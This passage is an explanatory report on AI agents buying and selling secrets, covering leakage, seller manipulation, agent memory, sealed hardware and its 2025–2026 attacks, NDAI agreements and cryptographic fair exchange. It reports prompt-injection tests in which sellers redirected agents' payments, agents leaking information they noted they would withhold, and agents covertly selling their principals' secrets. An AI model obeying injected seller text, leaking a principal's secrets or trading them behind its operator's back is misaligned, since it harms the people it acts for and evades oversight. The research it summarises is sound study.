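Telling an agent to disregard the secret is therefore not as safe as erasing it. In *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026), researchers gave models a secret word and told them not to reveal it in their writing. Someone choosing between two texts could identify the one written with a particular secret word up to 79% of the time, against 50% by chance. Telling the models more strongly to avoid anything related to the word didn't remove the leak, because the avoidance was also a clue.

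An agent can also leak information through its actions. *AgentTell* (2026) examined agents that browse the web for a user. In 1,383 sessions, the agent wrote in its memory that it would not share what it had learned, and in 784 of those it leaked the information anyway. One agent noted that it wouldn't reveal the user's subscription plan, and then opened the help page for that plan. An inspecting agent should therefore do nothing except answer "buy" or "pass" until it has forgotten what it read. It shouldn't explain its answer, because even its reasons for passing could reveal the information.

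Buyers leak information too. Every tender in the Information Bazaar reveals to sellers what the buyer wants to know and the most it could spend. In an example from *Conditional Recall*, an oil company's interest in buying a house suggests that there is oil underneath.

Sellers might even gain by forgetting their customers. In the paper's example, a shop sells to the same customer on two consecutive days, and the most he would pay each day is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1. If the shop remembers him, it charges $0.30 on the first day and doubles the price on the second if he buys. He expects this and buys on the first day only if he values the product at $0.60 or more, so the shop earns an average of $0.45 over the two days. If the shop forgets him, it charges $0.50 both days and earns an average of $0.50 in total.

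### Can a seller manipulate the agent?

An agent that inspects information before buying it reads whatever text the seller chooses to show it. That text could contain flattery, fake endorsements or instructions to buy. The last of these, placing commands to a model in text it will read, is called prompt injection.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested such tactics in a simulated market where agents chose restaurants and building contractors for customers. Some businesses added false awards, invented reviews, warnings about competitors or prompt injections to their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most tactics, though a strong prompt injection sometimes worked on Gemini. Prompt injection often led GPT-4o and two smaller open models to send all payments to the manipulative business.

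Better models may have made crude attacks less effective, but subtler influence can be hard to detect. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured it by adding one sentence to the description of one of two otherwise matched products, then raising that product's price until agents chose it only half the time. In 113,472 trials with seven models, they tested sentences such as a claim that over 10,000 customers had chosen the product. In six versions of the test, the product with the added sentence won at least 95% of choices when prices were equal, so the sentences looked about equally persuasive. But the price increases needed to cancel their effect ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. An agent isn't necessarily wrong to pay more for a popular product, but the seller can write the sentence whether or not it is true.

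A seller can sometimes win just by replying first. Bansal and colleagues found that agents accepted the first proposal they received between 60% and 100% of the time, which gave a fast reply 10 to 30 times the advantage of a better one. An information market with this bias would reward speed more than research. A simple remedy is to collect all the offers first and show them to the agent in random order. That would reduce the advantage of replying fast, though the order might still affect any one decision.

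None of these three experiments let the buyer's agent read the full information before paying. Inspection could help it resist false claims. For example, an agent that can read a customer list can check whether the names belong to real companies. But a long document has more room for manipulation than a short product description. A separate agent could check the document for hidden instructions, although the same text might fool both if they run on the same model.

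### What the agent can't erase

A language model's context window is the text it can see while it works, including its instructions, the conversation and any documents. Reading a secret there doesn't change the model itself. The operator can therefore easily make the agent forget the secret by closing the session and deleting the text, since the next session starts with the same model as before.

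Forgetting is much harder if the operator later trains a model on the conversation. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, and no single weight contains the secret. Researchers are working on ways to remove specific information from a trained model, known as machine unlearning, but a seller would do better to insist that nobody trains on the inspection.

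Most agents also store information outside the model. *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026) lists conversations, summaries, saved documents, user profiles and embeddings, which are numerical representations of text used for searching. An agent might delete a document but keep a summary that reveals its main point. It might also use a tool to look the information up again.

*Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026) describes a way to test whether an agent has forgotten something. Researchers ask the agent to forget a fact, such as what someone studied at university, and then try to recover it. They might ask about it indirectly, tell the agent to combine its notes, or order it to disregard earlier requests to forget. They also put the same question to a version of the agent that was never asked to forget, so that an agent gets no credit for forgetting a fact it hadn't stored.

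The safest design is probably a fresh copy of the agent for each inspection, with no lasting memory, no tools and no way to send out anything except its decision. The operator would then delete the whole copy instead of having to find every trace of the secret in a working agent.

But the operator could save the seller's document before the agent reads it, and so keep a copy even if the agent forgets the secret perfectly. Nothing so far prevents this. In the Information Bazaar, the market runs the buyers' agents, so sellers have to trust the market. If the buyer runs its own agent, the seller has to trust the buyer, unless something like sealed hardware can prevent copying. Covert trade is harder still, because an agent that buys secrets without its operator's knowledge can't promise to erase the operator's logs.

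## Can sealed hardware make the promise to forget credible?

Sealed hardware can make the promise to forget credible, provided the seller trusts whoever guards the machine. The hardware is meant to hide a secret even from the machine's owner, and it lets the seller check in advance that the program handling the secret will delete it if there is no sale. But in 2025 and 2026, researchers repeatedly got around these protections, in some cases with cheap equipment and a brief visit to the server. AI agents may also fail to use a secure machine well. In one experiment, more than half of the models tested held back most of an invention even after learning from a check that disclosure was safe.

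### What sealed hardware can prove

Whoever runs an ordinary computer can read anything in its memory, including a document that an AI agent is supposed to forget. Sealed hardware, also called a trusted execution environment or TEE, encrypts a chosen program's memory and stops other software from reading or changing it. Cloud companies rent out virtual machines (software that behaves like a separate computer) with this protection, usually Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP. Some chips that run AI models have it too. *Conditional Recall* cites measurements on Nvidia's Hopper chips in which the protection reduced performance by no more than 7%.

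Hiding the secret isn't enough, because the hidden program could itself save a copy for the buyer. The seller therefore needs an attestation, which is a signed statement from the hardware about the program it is running. A typical check has four steps:

1. The buyer and seller agree on a program and calculate its fingerprint, a short code that would change if anyone altered the program.
2. The sealed machine loads the program, and the processor calculates the fingerprint of what it has actually loaded.
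3. The processor signs a report containing that fingerprint and an encryption key that the program has just created. The chip's manufacturer vouches for the signature.
4. The seller checks the signature, compares the two fingerprints and uses the encryption key to send the secret to the program.

If the agreed program deletes everything when the buyer doesn't pay, the buyer is already committed to forgetting by the time it learns anything. The machine's owner can still copy the encrypted data, but shouldn't be able to decrypt it.

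*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's version of sealed hardware, explains that an attestation shows which code the machine loaded, but not whether the code is correct. A program with a bug might write the secret to a log file. The fingerprint of an AI model likewise shows which model is running, but not whether a cleverly written document could manipulate it. The primer adds that users still have to trust AMD and whoever physically hosts the machine. The host is usually the cloud company, so customers have to trust it not to tamper with the chips, even though they don't have to trust the company's own software.

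The seller might also check one machine and then send the secret to another. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that a team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that an attacker could divert a connection from a genuine sealed server to a compromised one without the user noticing. None of the seven ways the team tested of tying an attestation to a connection prevented this. The weakness affected real services, including the one Meta uses to process WhatsApp messages privately.

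### How an NDAI agreement works

Stephenson and colleagues use sealed hardware to build an "NDAI agreement", a name that combines "NDA" and "AI". In the solvent example, the method is worth $0.8 million to the buyer, and its owner can earn 40% of that ($0.32 million) without the buyer.

Each company first decides whether to let an agent inside a sealed machine act for it. If either refuses, there is no sale. If both agree, the buyer gives its agent a budget and the seller gives its agent the method. The seller's agent explains the method to the buyer's agent, which can examine it but can't send it outside. The agents then bargain over the price. If they agree, the machine releases the method to the buyer and the payment to the seller at the same time. If either agent rejects the deal, or time runs out, the machine deletes the session, including any record an auditor might want.

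The program that enforces this can be simple. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (Bottazzi and Park, 2026) summarizes it in a few lines of code that run the negotiation, return the contract if there is a deal and otherwise return nothing. The companies don't need to understand everything their agents might do, as long as this outer program controls what leaves the machine. The buyer still learns if its agent refused, which can reveal something about the secret.

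To find the price, Stephenson and colleagues use the Nash bargaining solution, a standard model of how two sides divide the gains from a deal. It picks the price P that maximizes the product of what each side gains compared with no deal. If the secret is worth ω to the buyer and its owner can earn αω alone, that product is

(P − αω) × (ω − P).

This is largest when P is halfway between αω and ω, so

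P = θω, where θ = (1 + α)/2.

For the solvent, θ is 0.7, so the buyer pays the seller 70% of the method's value, or $0.56 million, and keeps the other $0.24 million.

Stephenson and colleagues prove that if the agents perfectly represent their principals and the hardware is secure enough for the value of the secret, then in the only equilibrium the seller discloses everything and the buyer pays θω. Both do strictly better than they would without the sealed machine.

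The theorem also assumes that the agents know how much the seller could earn alone. By inspecting the solvent method, the buyer's agent might learn what the method is worth to a large manufacturer, but not how much a small company could earn from it with its one plant. Sealed hardware doesn't prevent the seller's agent from exaggerating that amount. If the agent convincingly claimed that the company could earn 60% of the value alone, the price would rise from $0.56 million to $0.64 million.

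The paper's rule for the budget also has a problem. The buyer is supposed to set the budget equal to the secret's value, or to the most the hardware can protect if that is less, but it has to do so before its agent sees the secret, when it doesn't yet know the value. A rule in one of the paper's appendices would work. It sets the budget at the price of the most valuable secret the seller might have. If secrets are worth up to $1 million and the seller's share is 0.7, the budget is $0.7 million, which is more than enough for the solvent method.

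A buyer might deliberately set a low budget to get a better deal. With a budget of $0.4 million, its agent couldn't pay the usual $0.56 million, and the seller would rather accept $0.4 million than keep a method that earns it $0.32 million. Stephenson and colleagues point out that the seller could respond by disclosing less. At the usual 70%, $0.4 million buys about $0.57 million worth of the method. The seller could keep the rest and earn another $0.09 million from it, for a total of $0.49 million, while the buyer would gain only $0.17 million instead of $0.24 million. The seller can only do this if the secret can be divided. If the method is useless without its last step, the low budget might get the buyer a better deal.

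### What happens when agents make mistakes

Stephenson and colleagues also consider a buyer's agent that aims for the right price but misses it by a random amount, equally likely to be anything from −E to +E. The seller's agent refuses offers that are too low and accepts those that are too high, so half of the possible deals fail and the buyer overpays in the rest.

Suppose secrets are equally likely to have any value up to $1 million, and the seller's share is 0.6. The buyer would gain $200,000 from the average deal if its agent made no mistakes. The average overpayment is E/2, so the buyer breaks even when E is $400,000. A budget cap of $600,000 raises that break-even point to $600,000 by preventing the worst overpayments.

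This improvement depends heavily on the seller's share. The same model gives these limits when the cap equals the price of the most valuable secret:

| Seller's share | Largest tolerable error, no cap | Largest tolerable error, with cap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | $450,000 | $1,010,000 |
| 0.6 | $400,000 | $600,000 |
| 0.7 | $300,000 | $360,000 |

With a share of 0.7, as in the solvent sale, the cap helps only slightly. The buyer gains little from each deal to begin with, and the cap is high enough to allow large overpayments.

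All of this assumes that the errors are random and average out to zero. Stephenson and colleagues suggest that a buyer could correct an agent that always overpays by telling it to offer less. They acknowledge that the predictions might change if errors are larger for more complex inventions. But sellers can also cause errors deliberately, for example by hiding instructions in the documents they ask an agent to inspect. If they could always push the agent to its cap, a buyer who set that cap at $600,000 would pay that much for secrets worth $500,000 on average. Sellers with worthless secrets would have the most to gain, so the average value would probably fall. The cap would still limit the buyer's loss to $600,000 per deal.

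### How valuable a secret can the hardware protect?

No machine is perfectly secure, so Stephenson and colleagues propose dividing the secret among several companies that provide sealed hardware. Each company holds a share that is useless until combined with enough of the others. If it takes k shares to reconstruct the secret, k companies have to conspire to steal it.

Suppose each provider's part in the theft has a probability p of detection, independently of the others, and that detecting one exposes them all. The conspiracy escapes detection with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance of detection is

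1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If the thieves succeed, each receives ω/k. If they fail, each pays a penalty C, which might include fines and lost customers. Theft doesn't pay as long as

(1 − p)ᵏ × ω/k ≤ [1 − (1 − p)ᵏ] × C,

and rearranging this gives the most valuable secret that the providers can protect:

ω ≤ kC × [1 − (1 − p)ᵏ] / (1 − p)ᵏ.

The paper prints this threshold, but it doesn't follow from the paper's first inequality. That inequality uses pᵏ, the chance of detecting every thief, as the probability of detection, which would imply that conspiracies become safer as they grow. The appendix has the correct version.

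If p is 0.1, a single provider can protect a secret worth 0.11C, while five can protect one worth 3.47C. Five do better because each thief gets a smaller share and there are more chances to detect the theft.

Most of this advantage can disappear if the providers' hardware shares a flaw. The five might then either all be detected or all escape detection, or one attacker might be able to break into all five machines in the same way.

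| Situation | Most valuable secret protected |
|---|---|
| One provider | 0.11C |
| Five providers, independent detection | 3.47C |
| Five providers conspire, and detection catches all or none | 0.56C |
| One attacker breaks into all five, with a 10% chance of detection | 0.11C |
| The attack leaves no trace | 0 |

Using chips from different manufacturers doesn't guarantee that their weaknesses are independent. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces two attacks from 2025 to the same weakness in how Intel's and AMD's server chips encrypt memory, which the manufacturers can fix only by changing the hardware. KU Leuven (2025), whose researchers helped develop one of those attacks, said that a person with physical access could carry it out without leaving a trace. If every provider could be attacked without a trace, the threat of punishment would offer no protection.

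Dividing the secret also helps only while it stays divided. The buyer's agent has to read it, and if one machine recombines the shares to allow this, the company running that machine can steal the secret alone. The providers could process the shares together without ever combining them. But *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a review by someone at Ritual, a company that builds on sealed hardware, warns that this adds delay and network traffic. Without such joint processing, the review notes, every extra operator that holds the whole secret is another place where it can leak.

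Stephenson and colleagues estimate that five large cloud providers could protect a secret worth about $1 billion if at least three of them had to cooperate to reconstruct it. They assume that the providers' sealed computing services will bring in a combined $15 billion a year in revenue, that 25% of this is profit, and that a provider caught stealing would lose the whole business. At a discount rate of 10%, that loss is worth about $7.5 billion per provider. They set p, the chance of catching a single thief, at only 0.005, but also assume that a conspiracy of three is as conspicuous as nine separate thieves, which raises the chance of detection to 4.4%.

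Without that last assumption, the limit falls to about $340 million. It also applies to the total value of everything the conspirators could steal at once, not to each secret separately. A market that held a thousand secrets like the solvent method would be protecting $800 million worth of information.

The thief might also be a technician who secretly copies a customer's data and has much less to lose than a cloud company. If getting caught would cost the technician $2 million in fines and future earnings, a 10% chance of detection would deter the theft only of secrets worth up to about $220,000, which is well below the value of the solvent method.

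### What the attacks of 2025 and 2026 mean for sellers

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes a physical attack on servers, first announced in October 2025, that hobbyists could carry out with less than $1,000 of equipment. Until recently, a seller might reasonably have thought such an attack required an expensive laboratory. By observing data on its way to a server's memory, the researchers extracted the attestation key from fully updated Intel machines, which let them produce valid attestations for unprotected programs. They also passed Nvidia's check while running AI workloads outside sealed hardware, and extracted keys from a protected virtual machine on AMD's newest server chips.

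*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) brought the cost of parts down to about $159, not counting design and assembly. The attack affects both Intel's and AMD's hardware. On Intel's TDX, it can expose a customer's data while the customer's virtual machine runs normally and its attestation stays unchanged. The attacker needs control of the server's software and one brief visit to install a small device. *DDRop* suggests that the attacker could be a rogue technician, someone who tampers with the server during delivery, or a government that can compel access.

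Other attacks don't require physical access to the machine. *Mior* (2026) describes how someone who controls a server's software could read and change protected memory on AMD machines and forge valid attestations. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports that software alone was enough to extract the root secret that an older AMD server chip relies on for attestation.

The manufacturers treat physical and software attacks very differently. After TEE.fail was announced, Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeated that physical attacks of this kind were outside the scope of its products' protections. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gave the same reason for not planning any mitigations. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them it couldn't fix the memory encryption in current processors with an update. At the time, The Hacker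 News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside research.

AMD issues fixes for software attacks, but they can take a while to reach users. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that AMD's first fixes for Mior and another attack, Skyfall, were dated August 2026, and that AMD planned to send further updates to server makers in November and December. Tom's Hardware reports that researchers told AMD about Fabricked, an earlier attack that also allowed forged attestations, in August 2025, and that the company published its guidance the following April. Sellers who used the affected machines during those eight months had no public warning, and a later fix can't recover a secret that someone has already copied.

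The seller of a valuable secret should therefore care a great deal about who has the machine. A buyer that keeps the machine in its own office has all the physical access it needs for an attack, so an attestation is weak evidence that the buyer can't read an $800,000 secret. The attack still takes skill, but a large manufacturer could hire someone with that skill for much less than the secret is worth.

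A guarded data centre belonging to a third company is much safer. According to Ritual's review, Google's data centres have armed guards, biometric checks and constant surveillance. The seller then relies mainly on the cloud company, with the sealed hardware as an extra barrier against intruders and dishonest employees. That might be enough for the solvent method. It is less reassuring for a secret that a government wants, because the government may be able to order the cloud company to cooperate and keep quiet about it.

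The seller also has to confirm that the machine is in the data centre, which standard attestations don't show. Chuang and colleagues recommend checking its location, or accepting only specific processors known to be in secure places. Intel has designed a way for a data centre's operator to sign a statement that it controls a given machine, but the review says the necessary tools had not yet been released. Someone asked the review's author whether to trust a billion dollars to a network of sealed machines that anyone could join. The author answered "No", but thought it would be possible eventually.

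### Do agents disclose more when they are told it is safe?

Even perfect hardware would achieve little if the seller's agent refused to reveal anything. Bottazzi and Park came to this question through Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and try to conceal their plans. They had AI players negotiate under NDAI rules, which guaranteed that plans wouldn't leak if talks failed. The players formed fewer and weaker alliances than with ordinary negotiation, although Bottazzi and Park had expected more. The players also sent fewer messages and played more selfishly.

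The paper gives no figures for the Diplomacy test, so it is hard to tell how large or reliable the effect was. Bottazzi and Park suspect that the agents didn't recognize that their conversations were protected. It is also possible that conversations help players build trust even when they don't lead to an agreement, and that deleting them removes this benefit.

They then ran a simpler experiment with ten models, each acting as the agent of an inventor. A buyer's agent asked for the full technical details of an invention, and the model wrote one reply. There were four versions of the situation:

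- The instructions said that there was no sealed hardware and that messages might leak.
- The instructions said that the agent was inside sealed hardware, but offered no way to check.
- The agent had to request an attestation check, which passed.
- The agent had to request an attestation check, which failed.

With ten inventions and five attempts at each, there were 2,000 runs in total. Claude Opus 4.6, which was also one of the ten models tested, scored each reply from 0 (disclosed nothing) to 1 (disclosed everything). None of the agents actually ran inside sealed hardware, and the attestation results were simulated.

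| Average disclosure | No protection | Bare claim | Check passed | Check failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten models | 0.303 | 0.445 | 0.468 | 0.091 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.184 | 0.237 | 0.640 | 0.091 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.587 | 0.894 | 0.926 | 0.437 |
| GPT-4o | 0.629 | 0.750 | 0.219 | 0.009 |

On average, the models disclosed very little more after a passed check than after an unsupported claim of security, but the effect varied widely between models. Seven disclosed more and three disclosed less. Without GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had the two largest drops, average disclosure would have risen from 0.39 to 0.54. These two disclosed nothing in at least half of their replies after a passed check. They may have distrusted the attestation, or just handled the extra step badly.

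All ten models disclosed less after a failed check, but GPT-5.2 still disclosed almost half of the average invention, and more than half when its instructions warned that messages might leak. An inventor who relied on it to notice danger could lose a lot.

The instructions probably influenced these results. Every version included a summary of Stephenson and colleagues' paper, which explains why an agent in sealed hardware can safely disclose its secret. The first version also contained an explicit warning, so the rise from 0.303 to 0.445 shows the difference between a warning and a reassurance. An agent told nothing about security might have behaved differently from agents given either message.

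How much an agent discloses is also an imperfect measure of whether it believes disclosure is safe. In Stephenson and colleagues' model, a rational seller in a secure machine should reveal everything, so holding back suggests that the seller doubts the machine's security. But an AI model might hold back because its developer trained it to be careful with confidential information, or reveal a lot because it tends to do what people ask. Bottazzi and Park acknowledge that the relationship may be more complicated for some models. Testing it in real sealed hardware would be awkward because researchers couldn't see the replies they wanted to score. They might be able to put the scoring model inside the machine too and let out only the scores.

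A company selling a secret can use ordinary software, rather than a language model, to verify the attestation and the machine's location before sending anything. It can then instruct its agent to disclose everything the sale requires. An agent secretly selling its company's information would have to arrange those checks itself.

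## What can cryptography and escrow guarantee without sealed hardware?

Cryptography and escrow can guarantee that a buyer gets a secret only if the seller gets paid, as long as both trust a third party, such as a person or a public ledger, to settle the exchange. They can also assure the buyer that the secret is genuine, but only if a program can check it, as it can with a password or the solution to a puzzle. A program can't check most of what companies and their agents would pay the most for, such as a rival's plans.

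### Why two traders can't manage it alone

In a fair exchange, either both sides get what the other promised or neither does. *Digital currency hardware wallets and the essence of money* (2022) quotes a stricter definition from the security researcher N. Asokan, which also requires that neither side learns anything more about the other's item if the exchange fails.

Suppose two agents agree to swap secrets through a series of messages. One of those messages will give the first agent enough to work out the second agent's secret. The second agent won't send that message unless it can already work out the first agent's secret. But if it can, it may as well stop there and keep both secrets. Sending everything at the same moment doesn't help because, as Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner point out in *Fair Exchange*, delivery over a network takes time and either side can break off partway. They credit Even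 and Yacobi with proving in 1980 that two distrustful parties can't guarantee a fair exchange without a trusted third party. *Digital currency hardware wallets and the essence of money* cites a 1999 paper by Pagnia and Gärtner for the same result.

The 1980 proof assumes that one message takes the recipient from knowing nothing to knowing everything. *A Randomized Protocol for Signing Contracts* (Even, Goldreich and Lempel, 1985) avoids this by having the two sides reveal their secrets one bit at a time. Two agents could swap encrypted documents and then take turns revealing bits of the keys. An agent that stops early is at most one bit ahead, so the other has about twice as much guessing left to do as the agent that stopped. Unlike selling a customer list in batches, this works for secrets that are useless in parts.

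Exchanging secrets bit by bit is fair only if both sides can guess the missing bits equally fast, which Even and colleagues assume. Suppose a small company could try every combination of 40 missing bits, and a large manufacturer could try every combination of 50. The manufacturer could stop with 50 bits to go and work out the rest, while the small company would need at least a thousand times its computing power to do the same.

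### A referee who waits for a complaint

The simplest remedy is for both sides to send their items to a third party, who checks them and passes them on. The third party has to take part in every trade and know what to check. The buyer could supply a program to do the checking, but Pagnia and colleagues warn that a dishonest buyer's program might send the buyer the secret and then report that the secret had failed. The third party would therefore have to run the program in isolation, so that it can't send anything to the buyer.

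In optimistic fair exchange, the third party does nothing unless someone complains. Pagnia and colleagues describe a version for selling data:

1. The seller encrypts the data with a random key, and encrypts that key so that only the third party can read it. The buyer receives both, with a signed description of the data.
2. The buyer pays.
3. The seller sends the key.

If the key doesn't arrive, the buyer takes the encrypted copy to the third party, which decrypts it. If the third party finds that the seller encrypted rubbish, the signature shows who cheated, but the buyer still needs another way to recover the money.

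*Optimistic Fair Exchange of Digital Signatures*, by Asokan, Shoup and Waidner, largely solved this problem for items such as electronic cheques and airline tickets. Each trader encrypts its item for the third party, and the other trader can verify that it is the right item without being able to read it. Either trader can go to the third party at any time and force a fair end to the exchange. Earlier versions relied on deadlines, which could leave one trader waiting while a stock quote, or next week's bid, lost its value.

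The traders can stay anonymous, which would suit agents selling their principals' secrets. But they would still have to find a third party they both trusted, and it could side with one of them. The method also guarantees only that the data match their description. For data such as stock quotes, Asokan and colleagues mention a suggestion that an independent authority could certify the data's quality.

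### Buying the solution to a puzzle

A blockchain is a public ledger that many computers keep in agreement. Some blockchains can run smart contracts, which are programs that hold money and pay it out under set conditions. According to *FileBounty* (2020), researchers generally treat such contracts as trusted third parties. Instead of trusting a particular person, traders rely on the network to keep running and to record their messages on time.

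A public ledger is a poor place to inspect a secret, because everyone can see what is on it. A zero-knowledge contingent payment gets around this by doing the inspection elsewhere. It uses a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Bitcoin Core (2016), the project behind Bitcoin's main software, announced the first such payment. Gregory Maxwell, who had proposed the idea in 2011, bought the solution to a 16-by-16 Sudoku from Sean Bowe for 0.10 bitcoin. It worked like this:

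1. The buyer writes a program that checks solutions. For a Sudoku, it checks that every row, column and block contains each symbol once and that the solution fits the clues. The buyer doesn't need to know how to solve the puzzle.
2. The seller encrypts the solution with a random key k and calculates the key's hash, y = H(k). A hash is a fingerprint that is easy to calculate from the key but practically impossible to reverse.
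3. The seller sends the buyer the encrypted solution and y. With them comes a zero-knowledge proof that the encrypted text passes the buyer's program and that y is the hash of the key that decrypts it.
4. The buyer checks the proof, then locks the payment on the ledger. The seller can collect it only by publishing a number whose hash is y.
5. The seller publishes k and collects the money, and the buyer uses k to decrypt the solution. If the seller hasn't collected within about a day, the buyer can take the money back.

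By the fourth step, k is worth as much to the buyer as the solution, and Bitcoin already supports selling a number with a known hash. Everyone can see k on the ledger, but it is useless without the encrypted solution. The seller should complete the last step well before the deadline, because a buyer who sees k just before then might also be able to reclaim the money.

The proof took about 20 seconds to make on a laptop and a few milliseconds to check. A longer checking program would take longer to prove but wouldn't add work for the ledger.

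Maxwell's version also let a dishonest buyer learn part of the secret. The proof system needs parameters that someone must create in advance, and it seemed safest for the buyer to do this because anyone who creates them dishonestly can forge proofs. Campanelli, Gennaro and colleagues (2017) found, in *Zero-Knowledge Contingent Payments Revisited*, that the buyer could choose parameters that made the seller's proof leak information. Their program extracted the value of one of a Sudoku's 256 cells without paying, and the same leak could reveal all of a yes-or-no secret.

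*Breaking, fixing, and extending zero-knowledge contingent payments*, a post on CITP's technology policy blog at Princeton, explains that only the version of Maxwell's idea that trusts the buyer's parameters is broken. Campanelli and colleagues suggested that the buyer and seller could create the parameters together, or that the seller could check them thoroughly, which takes a lot of computation. A faster check guarantees only that the buyer can't tell which of several valid answers the seller has. This does little to protect the seller when a Sudoku has just one answer, so they designed a different protocol in which they thought the faster check would be enough. *WI Is Not Enough* later showed that it wasn't, and described an attack on the repaired scheme. A careful seller should insist on a proof system that reveals nothing even when the buyer chooses the parameters, or on one that has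 no secret parameters.

### Letting the buyer complain afterwards

*FairSwap* (Dziembowski, Eckey and Faust, 2018) avoids the zero-knowledge proof by using a smart contract as a judge. The seller encrypts the file, along with the result of every step in the program that checks it, and gives the contract a fingerprint of the whole package. The buyer receives the package and locks the payment. The seller then publishes the key, and the buyer decrypts everything and repeats the check.

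If the file is wrong, either at least one step in the seller's results must be wrong or the final result is a failure. The buyer sends the contract a proof of misbehaviour, which consists of that one step and evidence that it belongs to the seller's package. The contract repeats the step and refunds the buyer if the complaint is right. If nobody complains in time, the seller gets the money.

The complaint can be very small. Suppose a one-gigabyte file is divided into about a million pieces, and the check calculates the file's hash by combining the pieces in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on. To dispute one of the first steps, the buyer would send two pieces, the hash the seller gave for them, and three chains of about 21 hashes each, linking these three items to the seller's fingerprint. That comes to roughly four kilobytes.

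FairSwap therefore spares the seller a proof that takes a lot of computation, but the ledger has more work to do if there is a dispute. The seller must also wait for the complaint period to end, and a buyer whose agent is offline during that period may pay for worthless data. Later work has mostly tried to reduce these drawbacks. *OptiSwap* (Eckey, Faust and Schlosser, 2019) made honest exchanges cheaper. *Fast, Favorable, and Fair Blockchain-based Exchange of Digital Goods using State Channels* (2024) reports that exchanges become cheaper and faster still with state channels, which let two traders deal with each other privately and use the ledger mainly to open the channel, close it or settle a dispute.

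Because complaints are public, they can be used for blackmail. *Privacy-preserving FairSwap* (Avizheh, Haffey and Safavi-Naini, 2022) gives the example of a contract that sets a high price for a good item and a lower price for an inferior one. A buyer who has received the good item could threaten to complain unless the seller accepts the lower price. The buyer would lose the dispute and pay in full, but part of the secret would already be on the ledger. A dishonest seller could also put the buyer's name in a worthless file, so that complaining would reveal who had tried to buy it. The paper proposes splitting each value in the check into random shares, so that the contract can resolve a complaint without receiving any information about the item.

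A more basic limitation is that such contracts generally assume everyone knows the hash of the right file, as Ersoy, Genç and colleagues point out in *Practical Exchange for Unique Digital Goods*. That is reasonable for a film or a piece of software with a published hash. But if a secret is unique, only the seller can supply the hash, and a buyer who doesn't trust the seller learns nothing from it.

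### Which secrets can a program check?

Even and colleagues call a secret recognizable if the receiver can't work it out but can tell it is genuine once it arrives. Their examples include the key to an encrypted message and a digital signature on a known document. Many valuable secrets are recognizable only in part.

| Secret | What a program can check | What the buyer still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
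| Password | Whether it matches a stored hash | Whether the owner is about to change it |
| Formal mathematical proof | Every step | Whether the theorem is useful |
| Customer list | Its size, format and duplicates | Whether the customers still buy anything |
| Solvent method | Whether a simulation predicts that it works | Whether it works in a real plant |
| Next week's bid | Whether the company signed the file | Whether the company will change its mind |
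| Forecast, plan or rumour | Very little until the event | Whether it is true |

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh note that zero-knowledge proofs can handle a very broad class of formally defined problems, and that extending them to informal ones is an active area of research. Stolen passwords are therefore among the easiest secrets to sell covertly. An agent could prove that it had a working password and exchange it for payment without a court or go-between, although the payment would leave a record on the ledger.

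A dataset falls in between. In paypub, which Bitcoin Core describes as an alternative to zero-knowledge proofs, the buyer sees a random sample before paying, and the seller has to unlock the rest to collect the money. Newer designs combine such samples with proofs that the seller's keys decrypt everything on offer. The samples let a person or an AI agent judge content that no simple program could.

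Sampling usually catches widespread fraud but can miss a few important errors. If 5% of the records are fake, a buyer who reads 60 at random has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of finding at least one. If only 0.1% are fake, the chance is about 6%. The buyer also keeps the 60 records without paying for them, which may give away too much if the list has only a few valuable customers.

Another idea is to use an AI model as the checking program. The seller would prove that a particular model had judged the secret valuable. But the seller could privately test thousands of worthless texts until one fooled the model. Pagnia and colleagues describe a simple version of this problem, in which a seller who knows that the buyer's program looks for certain keywords writes a meaningless text containing them. An agent that inspects the text inside sealed hardware is harder to fool this way, at least if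 the buyer keeps the agent's instructions private, because the seller can't test texts on it as easily.

For a forecast, escrow can hold the payment until the outcome is known. Suppose a seller tells a buyer that a rival will bid $4.2 million. The buyer locks $100,000 in a contract beforehand, and the seller gives the contract a hash of the figure combined with random digits, so that nobody can guess the figure from the hash. When the customer publishes the bids, the seller reveals the figure to the contract and collects the money if it was right. Whoever reports the bids to the contract becomes another trusted third party. The arrangement fails if the buyer can change the outcome. For example, a company that learns of a planned strike may prevent it, which makes the warning look false.

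If nobody can ever verify whether a secret was good, the traders can use the threat of losses to deter each other from cheating. *FileBounty* describes NashX, a system in which both sides deposit more than the trade is worth and may lose everything if either defaults. A seller with less to lose could demand extra money by threatening to destroy both deposits, and *FileBounty* warns that NashX doesn't prevent this extortion.

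### What a proof leaves out, and what it gives away

Even a valid proof may leave out something the buyer needs to know. Stephenson and colleagues imagine a buyer who wants a forklift and asks for proof that the item can lift 10,000 pounds without using much petrol. The seller proves it and the buyer pays, but the item is an elephant. The buyer hadn't thought to ask about other properties that matter, such as how much water it drinks or whether it copes badly with emotional neglect.

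The buyer could ask for more proofs, but each takes computing time, and it is hard to know what to ask about an unfamiliar invention. For the solvent method, a manufacturer might demand proof of the yield and the cost of ingredients but forget to ask whether the process corrodes its equipment. An agent that can see the whole invention would recognize what it is and ask more sensible questions.

The other objection is that a proof can be valuable in itself. Stephenson and colleagues give the example of the Manhattan Project, which would have helped rival programmes avoid dead ends just by announcing that it had achieved a controlled nuclear chain reaction.

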